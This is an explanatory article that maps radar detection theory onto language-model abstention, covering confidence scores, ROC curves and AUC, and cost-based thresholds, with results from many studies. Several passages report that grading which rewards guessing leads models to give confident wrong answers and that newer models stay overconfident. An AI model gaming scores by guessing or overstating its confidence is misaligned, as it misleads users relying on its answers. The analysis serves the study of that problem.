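# What radar detection theory offers for calibrating when language models should abstain

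## Detecting a target and deciding whether to answer

Detection theory is the branch of statistics for deciding whether something is there when the evidence is noisy. Engineers developed it for radar, which finds aircraft and ships by sending out radio pulses and picking up the echoes. A comparable decision arises each time someone asks a factual question of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model can nearly always produce an answer, so either the model or the software around it must decide whether that answer is reliable enough to give. Withholding the answer, for example by replying "I don't know", is called abstention.

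### One radar cell

A radar receiver divides the space it scans into cells, each covering a small span of distance and direction, and measures the strength of the echo from every cell. Even an empty cell gives a nonzero reading, because the random motion of electrons in the receiver's hardware produces small fluctuating currents and voltages, as Wichchukit and O'Mahony explain in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* (2010). An aircraft in the cell adds its echo to this noise. There are therefore two hypotheses about a cell's reading, x: either noise alone produced it, or a target plus noise did.

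Readings from noise scatter around a low average and readings from a target scatter around a higher one, but the two spreads overlap, so no rule can sort every reading correctly. The receiver compares x with a threshold T and declares a target when x is larger. If a target is there, this gives a detection (psychologists call it a hit) or, when x falls short, a miss. If there is only noise, the result is a false alarm or a correct rejection. Two rates describe the performance:

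P_D = probability that x > T when a target is present

P_FA = probability that x > T when there is only noise

Suppose both spreads are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for noise alone and at 2 for a target plus noise. A threshold of 1 then gives a detection rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts false alarms to about 2%, but the radar misses half the targets. Lowering it to 0 catches 98% of targets but produces false alarms in half of the empty cells. Only a stronger echo or a quieter receiver improves both rates at once.

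Detection theorists therefore keep two quantities apart. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas, where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function:

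d′ = z(P_D) − z(P_FA)

c = −½ [z(P_D) + z(P_FA)]

At all three thresholds above, d′ is 2, while c is 0, 1 and −1 respectively. A positive c means the detector is cautious.

### One factual question

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

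Software around the model could treat one of those dates as a draft answer and give it a confidence score. One simple score is the share of repeated attempts that agree with the draft, here one in three. With a threshold of one half, the system would withhold the date and reply "I don't know". If asked for the capital of France, a model would presumably give the same city every time, and the answer would pass. Other scores use the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer, or readings of its internal state. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues, describes many of them.

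The comparison with a threshold can also take place inside the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) imposed a confidence threshold on a model from outside and fitted the probability of abstention as an S-shaped function of that threshold, the model's own confidence and the difficulty of the question. The fitted curve gives the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* interprets a similar curve in radar terms, matching its slope to d′ and its crossing point to c. Near such a threshold, the model may answer on one occasion and abstain on another with the same confidence, whereas a threshold applied in software gives the same decision each time.

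The two problems line up as follows.

| | Radar | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Case to decide | One cell | One question with a draft answer |
| Target | An aircraft or ship is in the cell | The draft answer is right |
| Noise only | The cell is empty | The draft answer is wrong |
| Score | Strength of the echo | Confidence score |
| Detection | Declaring a target that is there | Giving a right answer |
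| Miss | Overlooking a target | Abstaining when the answer would have been right |
| False alarm | Declaring a target in an empty cell | Giving a wrong answer |
| Correct rejection | Declaring nothing in an empty cell | Abstaining when the answer would have been wrong |

The match is looser in one respect. An aircraft's presence doesn't depend on the receiver, but the "target" in the right-hand column depends on the particular model's draft, so the same question can be a target for one model and noise for another.

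### Conventions and terms

Researchers disagree about what should count as the target, or signal. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) treats the signal as evidence sufficient to justify an answer, which is close to the table above. On this account, a model may give false answers because it cannot tell good evidence from bad, or because its criterion for asserting something is too liberal. Much other work treats the error as the target and builds detectors of hallucinations, the field's name for plausible falsehoods. A false alarm then means flagging an answer that was right. One such detector, semantic entropy, measures uncertainty over the meanings of a model's answers and flags the ones the model has probably made up.

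From here on, the target is a right answer, and a false alarm is a wrong answer that reaches the user. In these terms, a hallucination detector that flags 90% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 80%.

Machine-learning researchers call it selective prediction when a system answers only the cases whose score clears the threshold. They usually report two other numbers, the answer rate and selective risk. The answer rate, which many papers call coverage, is the share of all questions that get an answer. Selective risk is the share of answers that are wrong. Both depend on the base rate, which is the share of questions the model would get right if it answered every one.

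In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and gave no answer to the rest, so its answer rate was 36.8% and its selective risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, was about 57%. The older o4-mini answered 97.4% of the questions with a selective risk of about 79%.

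These figures don't give the base rate, because nobody sees the answers that a model withholds. But Kalai and colleagues also ran the test with an instruction to guess when unsure. GPT-5-mini then got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, which approximates their base rates. For GPT-5-mini, that implies a detection rate of roughly 73% (16.0 out of 21.8) and a false-alarm rate of roughly 27% (20.8 out of 78.2). For o4-mini, both rates are close to 100%. The two models can answer about the same share of the questions correctly but differ in how readily they answer. We can't tell from these numbers whether o4-mini's confidence is also a worse guide to its accuracy, because a detector that declares a target nearly every time reveals very little about its score.

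With b for the base rate, the quantities fit together like this:

answer rate = b · P_D + (1 − b) · P_FA

selective risk = (1 − b) · P_FA / answer rate

If GPT-5-mini kept its two rates on an easier test with a base rate of 80%, its selective risk would fall from 57% to about 8%. In a paper on abstention, an unqualified "error rate" can mean either P_FA or selective risk, and the difference is large.

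"Calibration" has two meanings. Probability calibration means that stated confidence matches how often answers are right. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Threshold calibration means using labelled questions to choose a threshold that keeps some error rate below a target. These questions are called the calibration set.

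Neither kind of calibration requires the other. A forecaster who gives the average frequency of rain as the forecast every morning is well calibrated on average, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose a dry day. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, which has no calibration error. A threshold, meanwhile, works on any score that tends to be higher for right answers, even if the score isn't a probability. Radar thresholds, for example, apply to echo strength.

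### From wartime radar to machine learning

Wichchukit and O'Mahony date detection theory's application to radar to 1938–1945, when the task was to pick enemy aircraft out of receiver noise. Researchers at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group developed the mathematical theory in the following decade. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote papers on ideal detectors there, and Spike Tanner, John Swets and David Green applied the ideas to psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli.

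A listener who often reports hearing a faint tone may have sharp hearing or may be quick to say yes, and the theory gave psychologists a way to separate the two. In Wichchukit and O'Mahony's example from food science, a taster looking for slight rancidity scores 68% hits and 30% false alarms. Encouraging the taster to report rancidity more readily raises both rates, while making the sample more rancid raises hits to 80% and leaves false alarms at 30%. Percent correct alone would not distinguish the two effects. Swets later applied the method to medical diagnosis, including the ROC curve, which plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves.

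In 1970, C. K. Chow published an analysis of the trade-off in pattern recognition between errors and rejections (cases the machine declines to classify). Kalai and colleagues cite that paper as a source of the classic approach to controlling abstention. By 2021, researchers in language processing were working on the same trade-off, which they called selective prediction.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a two-part explanation of why a model like o4-mini answers nearly everything, with one part for each of the two stages of training.

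In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Kalai and colleagues show that any such model can serve as a detector of valid statements if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the detector's error rate, less some correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. The detector fails on facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will answer at least 20% of birthday questions falsely, even when the data contain no errors.

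Later training could teach the model to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better for any p above zero. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, and over thousands of questions such guesses raise a model's score. In radar terms, the best threshold under this grading is the lowest possible one, as it would be for an operator who received a bonus for every aircraft reported and faced no penalty for false alarms. Subtracting points for wrong answers raises the best threshold.

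Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know"; the tenth gave partial credit at most. In an experiment added in their 2026 paper, four models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the same model judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, but the model's score with one point deducted per error rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

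The arithmetic is sound, but the benchmark survey only indirectly supports the claim that developers select models on such scores strongly enough to produce the guessing. Some tests now discourage guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) penalises wrong guesses and separately reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses wrong when it does not know the answer. This rate is close to P_FA. In late 2026, a different model led Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the benchmark on each measure. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 68%, Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate, and Gemini 4 Carbon the best overall score.

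### Not knowing and refusing

Models also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Wen and colleagues sort the reasons for abstaining into the query (whether it can be answered), the model's knowledge, and human values, which covers requests that threaten safety or privacy. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may have drafted a correct answer with confidence, so counting that refusal as a miss would distort the detection rate. The comparison with radar therefore excludes refusals on grounds of harm, but it includes unanswerable questions, which count as noise because any specific answer to them is wrong.

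The remaining problem is one of detection, with the same four outcomes as a radar cell, but radar engineers can measure noise by itself. A receiver can record the noise from empty space, and many radars continually adjust the threshold to the noise in neighbouring cells without anyone having to confirm what those cells contain. For a language model, the noise is wrong answers, and someone has to know the right answer to identify them. Wrong answers may also look different from one subject to the next, and several models may make the same mistake. Which parts of radar theory carry over to abstention depends on how far each relies on noise that is measurable on the spot, the same from place to place, and different from one sensor to another.

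## How well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones

A radar receiver measures the strength of an echo directly, but developers have to construct a language model's confidence score from whatever they can observe about its answers. If wrong answers tend to score as high as right ones, no threshold will separate the two.

### The main scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each token that might come next. The product of the chosen tokens' probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, but it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Researchers therefore usually average the logarithms over the answer's L tokens:

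score = (1/L) · Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the score is the mean of their natural logs, −0.34, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.71 per token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen option can serve as the score.

Token probability takes very little computation, but companies often withhold it from users of their commercial models (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *ConfidenceBench*). Token probability also depends on how natural the wording is. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small models compute the probability of the reference answer to a question and of their own wrong answer. In most conditions, the models' own wrong answers had higher probabilities. However, the reference answers scored well above random wrong answers, so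 the probabilities carried some information about truth.

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the numbers tend to bunch. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that more than 78% of the responses in *Rescaling confidence* (2026) fell on three round numbers. Stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), models rated a right answer 0.114 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) when it appeared in its standard form rather than as an accepted alternative. They rated the standard form only 0.056 higher than another model's wrong answer. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True" as the score.

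Agreement scores compare several answers to the same question, sampled with some randomness. The simplest score is the fraction of sampled answers that match the draft answer. Lexical similarity measures how many words the sampled answers share and in what order, so "Paris" and "It is the city of Paris" count as quite different.

Semantic entropy compares meanings. Software draws, say, ten answers, and a smaller language model checks them in pairs. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The software then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, or just counts them, to get the group's share p of the total. The entropy is

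SE = −Σ p · ln p

summed over the groups. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0. A split of eight and two gives 0.50, and ten different meanings give 2.30. High entropy signals doubt, so the confidence score is the entropy with its sign reversed. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes two weaknesses: a small sample can miss meanings that the model might have produced, and the groups ignore degrees of similarity.

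All of these scores work without labelled examples. A correctness probe, by contrast, is a small classifier trained on labelled questions to predict from the model's internal activity whether the model will answer correctly.

### From two spreads to one curve

The two bell curves from the radar cell can also represent confidence scores, with the curve around 0 for wrong answers and the curve around 2 for right answers. Lowering the threshold step by step produces the following rates.

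| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% | 2 |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 98% | −1 |
| −1 | 84% | 99.9% | −2 |

The ROC curve joins these points, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. It climbs steeply and then flattens towards the top right corner. A useless score gives a diagonal line, because any threshold lets through the same share of right answers as of wrong ones. Changing the criterion moves the position along the curve determined by the sensitivity d′.

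AUC, the area under the curve, condenses it to one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Take three right answers with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones with 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. For two bell curves of equal width,

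AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A d′ of 0 gives 0.5, a d′ of 1 gives 0.76 and a d′ of 2 gives 0.92.

When answers share the same confidence score, there are fewer thresholds to choose from. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested models' stated confidence on an educational marking task. Gemini Lite used three different values and had an AUC of 0.678, while Claude Haiku used 13 and had an AUC of 0.857. But more values don't guarantee better separation, since GPT Nano used 36 and had an AUC of 0.757.

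When a model abstains on its low-confidence answers, a higher AUC can matter more than higher overall accuracy. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli tested models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Gemma-2 was right on 62.7% of all questions and Llama-3-Instruct on 58.4%, but Llama-3-Instruct had the higher AUC (0.833 versus 0.760). When Cacioli kept only the half of each model's answers with the highest token-probability scores, Llama-3-Instruct was right on 82.8% and Gemma-2 on 80.1%.

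### Rescaling the score

Suppose a model states 99%, 90% or 70% confidence, and its answers at those levels are right 85%, 60% and 30% of the time. Replacing each stated figure with the observed one repairs the probability calibration. It leaves the order of the answers alone, so it can't improve the ROC curve. The rule "answer above 80%" on the old scale lets through exactly the same questions as "answer above 45%" on the new one. In general, for any strictly increasing function g,

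x > T exactly when g(x) > g(T)

Every threshold on the original score therefore has a matching threshold on the rescaled score, with the same detection and false-alarm rates. A rescaling function with flat stretches would create ties and could lose information. Rescaling each subject separately can change the overall curve, since it may move a history answer above a physics answer that previously ranked higher.

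*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports results for a DeepSeek model on 99 TriviaQA questions. The model's P(True) averaged 0.776, although 90.9% of its answers were right. P(True) had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence) of 0.133, compared with 0.064 for another score, called support. But P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUC of 0.920 compared with 0.765 for support. P(True) is therefore the better basis for abstention, and rescaling could correct its underconfidence. This comparison is based on only about nine wrong answers.

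The same threshold can produce different error rates for different models, even when their AUCs are equal. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) found an AUC of 0.865 for both Mercury Decide and Clef. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, 7.39% of Mercury Decide's were wrong, compared with 3.37% of Clef's. Mercury Decide gave 82% of its answers a probability that high, while Clef gave 65%. Part of the gap in error rates may therefore come from how each model scales its probabilities, and a higher threshold for Mercury Decide might narrow it.

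### Temperature as a threshold

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. The model computes a number z for each candidate token and makes that token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At a low temperature, the leading candidate takes nearly all the probability, and raising the temperature gives weaker candidates a larger share.

Changing the rewards and penalties moves a human observer's criterion but not their sensitivity. Temperature seems similar, because it changes how the numbers z turn into responses but not the numbers themselves. Cacioli tested this analogy in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, published in March 2026, and preregistered the prediction that temperatures between 0.1 and 1.0 would shift the criterion but leave AUC unchanged.

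The three models were Llama-3-8B-Base, which has only been pretrained, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which were also trained to follow instructions. They have 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. The confidence score was the average log probability of the answer's tokens, and software marked the answers against reference lists.

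The criterion moved as predicted, but AUC also rose for every model on both sets of questions. It increased by between 0.071 and 0.146 from the lowest temperature to the highest, whereas Cacioli had treated changes of up to 0.016 as equivalent to no change. Accuracy fell at the same time, so choosing the temperature with the highest AUC would have meant choosing the one with the fewest right answers. On TriviaQA, for example, Llama-3-Base went from 59.2% right to 33.6% while its AUC rose from 0.751 to 0.857.

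The analogy fails because changing a model's temperature may change the answer being scored, whereas changing a human listener's rewards doesn't change the tone. Cacioli attributes the rise in AUC to a wider spread of scores at high temperatures, not to a gain in knowledge. Many of the extra errors presumably come from improbable tokens, which lower the score and so make those errors easy to detect.

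Training to follow instructions came closer to a pure change of criterion. In an exploratory comparison of one pair, the two versions of Llama-3 differed by only 0.055 in sensitivity on TriviaQA but by 0.480 in criterion at a temperature of 1. Prompts asking for caution worked less well. They made the two instruction-trained models refuse 8% to 11% of questions but also reduced their sensitivity.

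The marking was a serious weakness. A human check of 1,200 judgements found that the software had missed 30.1% of the right answers. The July revision of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, which reuses the data and adds Gemma-2-9B, shows that the software missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, often because the answer sat inside a longer sentence. This contradicts Cacioli's argument in the March paper that such misses would affect all conditions alike.

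With better marking, Cacioli measured how much of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness the score removes. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, this hardly changed for three of the four models, and only Llama-3-Base showed a clear rise. This doesn't directly contradict the March result, because the temperature range was narrower and the measure was different. Still, the increase looks solid for Llama-3-Base and much less so for the other two. How Cacioli grouped the scores into bins also mattered. For Mistral at a temperature of 1, the March analysis gave an AUC of 0.713, while the later method gave 0.855 before the marking was corrected.

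### Spreads of unequal width

The bell curves for right and wrong answers can differ in width. Researchers check this by converting both axes of the ROC curve with z, the inverse normal function from the formula for d′. If both distributions are bell curves, the converted curve is a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores divided by that of the right answers' scores, so equal widths give a slope of 1.

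In March, Cacioli found slopes from 0.52 to 0.84, which means that scores varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the slopes were 0.54 to 0.63 for the instruction-trained models and 0.78 and 0.84 for the base model. The slope is typically about 0.80 for human recognition memory. Cacioli suggests that some right answers are very familiar to a model and others are at the edge of its knowledge, while wrong answers are guesses with scores in between.

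The July figures on TriviaQA are 0.78 for Mistral, 0.91 for Llama-3-Instruct, 1.01 for Gemma-2 and 1.18 for Llama-3-Base. The later method had already given 1.18 for Llama-3-Base with the old marks, so better marking doesn't explain that model's move past 1. Even in the March paper, a second way of fitting the same data gave 1.17. The widths seem to differ between models, but whether the base model's figure is above or below 1 depends on the method of analysis.

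Unequal widths mean that a single threshold is no longer exactly the best test. For a given false-alarm rate, the highest possible detection rate comes from answering whenever the likelihood ratio Λ exceeds some constant. Λ(x) is how common the score x is among right answers divided by how common it is among wrong ones. A threshold on x is equivalent only if Λ rises steadily with x. Let wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and right answers mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

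ln Λ(x) = x²/2 − (x − μ)²/(2σ²) − ln σ

If confidence scores x are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for wrong answers and mean μ > 0 and standard deviation σ for right ones, the log-likelihood ratio shows how strongly a score favors a right answer. When σ is 1, the squared terms cancel and the ratio's log is μx − μ²/2, a rising straight line. When σ is larger than 1, it is a parabola with its lowest point at x = −μ/(σ² − 1). Below that point, lower scores make a right answer more likely, because the wider distribution of right answers has the higher density at both extremes.

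With μ = 2 and σ = 2 (a slope of 0.5), right answers are more common than wrong ones at scores above 1.24 and below −2.57. The ideal test would have the model answer in both regions. But the lower one holds only 1.1% of right answers and 0.5% of wrong ones, so ignoring it makes very little difference. The lower region also depends on the far tails, where real scores are least likely to follow a bell curve.

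### Where AUC misleads

Width has a much larger effect at a strict threshold. Suppose two scores both have an AUC of 0.84, but the first has a slope of 0.57 and the second a slope of 1.18. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, where the system gives only 1% of the answers that would be wrong, it can give 43% of those that would be right using the first score, but only 11% using the second. The second score is better only at false-alarm rates above about 26%. AUC doesn't show this difference because it averages over all false-alarm rates, including those that nobody would accept.

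*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026) treats a hallucination as the target, so a false alarm means flagging a question that the model answers correctly. A question counts as answered correctly if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers match the reference. In one extreme case, Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, lexical similarity had an AUC of 85.57% but detected 0% of the hallucinations when false alarms were limited to 10%.

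Reversing which class is the target leaves AUC unchanged but swaps the roles of the two rates. In the terms used here, a system that had to keep at least 90% of the right answers would have let through every wrong one. Another score in the same table, which measures similarity of meaning, had an AUC of 94.60% and caught 86% of hallucinations at the same limit.

Li and colleagues don't explain the zero, but tied scores could be the cause. If more than 10% of the correct questions share the most suspicious score, the detector has to flag every question with that score or none. Their result for Llama-2-13B would fit this explanation. Detection averaged 30% over ten repetitions with a standard deviation of 20 points, as might happen if the threshold fell on different sides of such a group in different repetitions.

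Semantic entropy also produces tied scores among the most confident answers. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one general and two medical question sets. Each set had 1,000 questions, with 150 reserved for the final test. For each question, the model wrote one answer at a low temperature for marking and ten at a higher temperature for computing the entropy. A correctness probe used the model's internal state from just before it began to answer.

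On TriviaQA, entropy had the higher AUC for Llama (0.884 against 0.813 for the probe) and for Ministral, but the probe was better for Qwen (0.888 against 0.844). The two tied for Gemma. Many of Qwen's answers had zero entropy, including some wrong ones where the model had given the same false answer ten times. No entropy threshold can remove these errors without also removing the right answers that have zero entropy. If 15% of the zero-entropy answers are wrong, selective risk can't fall below about 15% unless the system abstains on every question. The probe gave different scores to many of these zero-entropy answers.

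Phillips and colleagues then combined entropy and the probe into one score. On TriviaQA this raised the AUC for Qwen and Gemma but lowered it for Llama and Ministral. For Ministral on biomedical questions, entropy alone had a higher AUC than the combination (0.811 against 0.791), but it could not bring selective risk down to 15% at any useful answer rate. When the researchers set thresholds for strict targets, the actual share of wrong answers with entropy stayed well above those targets, while the combined score followed them more closely.

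The combination didn't reliably help on the hardest medical set, where the models were right only 17% to 23% of the time. The probe also requires labelled answers. Long answers cause a different problem for entropy, because two correct explanations rarely have the same meaning. When Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a model that reasons at length, a version of semantic entropy based on counting groups had an AUC of 0.34, which is worse than chance. Right answers tended to look less certain than wrong ones.

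### Mistakes in the marking

Every AUC depends on a person or program marking which answers were right. If the marking program and the confidence score share a bias, predicting the program's mistakes raises the score's AUC. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes how answer length distorts the measured AUC when a program tends to mark long answers wrong and the score also falls with length.

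Lexical similarity may have benefited in this way. Li and colleagues' main marking method compares an answer's words with those of the reference, much as lexical similarity compares the sampled answers with one another. When they used a language model for marking instead, lexical similarity's AUC for Mistral-7B on TriviaQA fell from 85.57% to 75.91%, while most other scores improved slightly. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) found that automatic marks on TriviaQA were often wrong and that the errors greatly affected the ranking of systems, so its main comparison uses 455 answers marked by hand.

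### Frontier models

The largest comparison of recent models is Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026). In it, 33 models each answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested five GPT models on 108 medical questions. The table also includes figures from two studies described above.

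| Model | Score | Questions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Stated confidence | MMLU | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stated confidence | MMLU | 0.765 |
| GPT-5.4 | Stated confidence | MMLU | 0.649 |
| GPT-5 | Confidence rating | 108 medical | 0.919 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Option probability | 1,271 medical | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek | Stated confidence | 99 TriviaQA | 0.956 |
| Claude Sonnet | Stated confidence | 99 TriviaQA | 0.937 |

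If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.806 would mean that a system limited to a 10% false-alarm rate could give 48% of its right answers. At 0.649 it could give only 23%, and at 0.919 about 76%. These differences are large in practice, but the rows can't be used to rank the models, because the questions and scores differ. The type of score matters even for a single model. For 20 of the 33 models, Cacioli also had results from a test in which the models chose to keep or withdraw each answer. Their AUCs on that test did not correlate with their AUCs for stated confidence on MMLU.

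AUC can also rise for reasons that have little to do with better self-assessment. It rose from 0.708 to 0.798 between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and from 0.565 to 0.771 between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. On the questions that Opus 4.1 got confidently wrong and Opus 4.5 still got wrong, average confidence fell from about 89 to 81. Gemma 4 instead corrected 83% of Gemma 3's confident mistakes, but its stated confidence averaged 91 on the questions it got wrong that Gemma 3 had got right.

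Overconfidence persists in newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined models from six companies on question-answering tasks. Of 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence, 120 had a confidence of at least 80. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5's scores were more spread out. Rescaling could bring GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence into line with its accuracy, but a threshold could use only the differences within that narrow band to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

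*ConfidenceBench* reports the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome. It reflects both calibration and separation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores among 15 models, at 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

As models make fewer errors, AUC gets harder to measure. GPT-5 answered 94.4% of the 108 medical questions correctly, so its AUC of 0.919 depends on six errors. GPT-5.5 made none, which left its AUC undefined. Harder questions would produce more errors, but those errors might not resemble the ones models make in ordinary use.

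## Choosing a threshold from costs and base rates

An ROC curve shows the combinations of detection rate and false-alarm rate that a score can achieve. Choosing among them requires judging how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and often estimating the base rate. Detection theory has two classical rules for this. The Bayes rule minimises expected cost, while the Neyman-Pearson rule caps the false-alarm rate and maximises the detection rate under that cap.

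### The Bayes rule

Let a right answer be worth B and a wrong answer cost C, both compared with abstaining, which counts as 0. As before, b is the base rate. Write f₁(x) for how common the score x is among right answers and f₀(x) for how common it is among wrong ones. Answering at score x pays off on average if

b · f₁(x) · B > (1 − b) · f₀(x) · C

The likelihood ratio Λ(x) is f₁(x)/f₀(x), so rearranging gives the Bayes rule:

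answer when Λ(x) > (1 − b)/b · C/B

Take the two bell curves from earlier, with wrong answers centred at 0 and right answers at 2. The rule then gives these thresholds:

| Base rate | C/B | Λ must exceed | Threshold on x | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 95% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.46 | 71% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 79% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 15 | 2.35 | 36% | 0.9% |

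The score separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in all four rows. But the best policy withholds nearly two-thirds of the right answers when questions are hard and errors are heavily penalized, and only 5% when questions are easy and errors are lightly penalized.

The rule is simpler if the score is a calibrated probability p that the answer is right. By Bayes' theorem, p/(1 − p) equals Λ · b/(1 − b), and substituting this into the rule gives

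answer when p > C/(B + C)

The threshold doesn't depend separately on the base rate because p already includes it. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, for both easy and hard questions.

This works only if p is calibrated for the questions people ask, and raw confidence often isn't. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested six open-weight models on eight sets of tasks and found average confidence between 74% and 97% but error rates between 3% and 80%. A system that compared such confidence scores with a 91% threshold could answer many questions on which it should abstain under the rule.

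### A penalty that sets the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose a way to build the Bayes rule into a test. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level that the test's instructions announce. A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from giving it. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, turns this into p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore gains points exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. At t = 0 it disappears, which brings back ordinary grading and the incentive to guess.

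The announcement matters because a model otherwise has no information about which errors the test penalizes heavily. Outside a test, nobody announces t, and the right value varies from question to question. A wrong date of birth in a pub quiz does almost no harm, but a wrong drug dose can kill. A chatbot that uses one threshold for both will abstain too often on quiz questions or too rarely on dosing questions.

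### The Neyman-Pearson rule

Costs and base rates are often hard to state. An air-defence commander has no agreed figure for the cost of a missed bomber, and the share of cells that contain an aircraft changes by the hour. The Neyman-Pearson rule needs neither number. The engineer picks the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and looks for the decision rule that has the highest detection rate without exceeding α. The solution is again to declare a target when Λ(x) > k, but the engineer now sets k so that the false-alarm rate is exactly α.

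No other rule detects more targets while keeping the false-alarm probability within α. Each score that the radar treats as a target adds to both the detection probability and the false-alarm probability, and Λ is the ratio of the first addition to the second. If a rival rule drops some scores with Λ above k and adds others with Λ below k, it loses more than k units of detection probability for each unit of false-alarm probability it removes, and gains fewer than k for each unit it adds. Since its total false-alarm probability can't be higher, it can't detect more targets overall.

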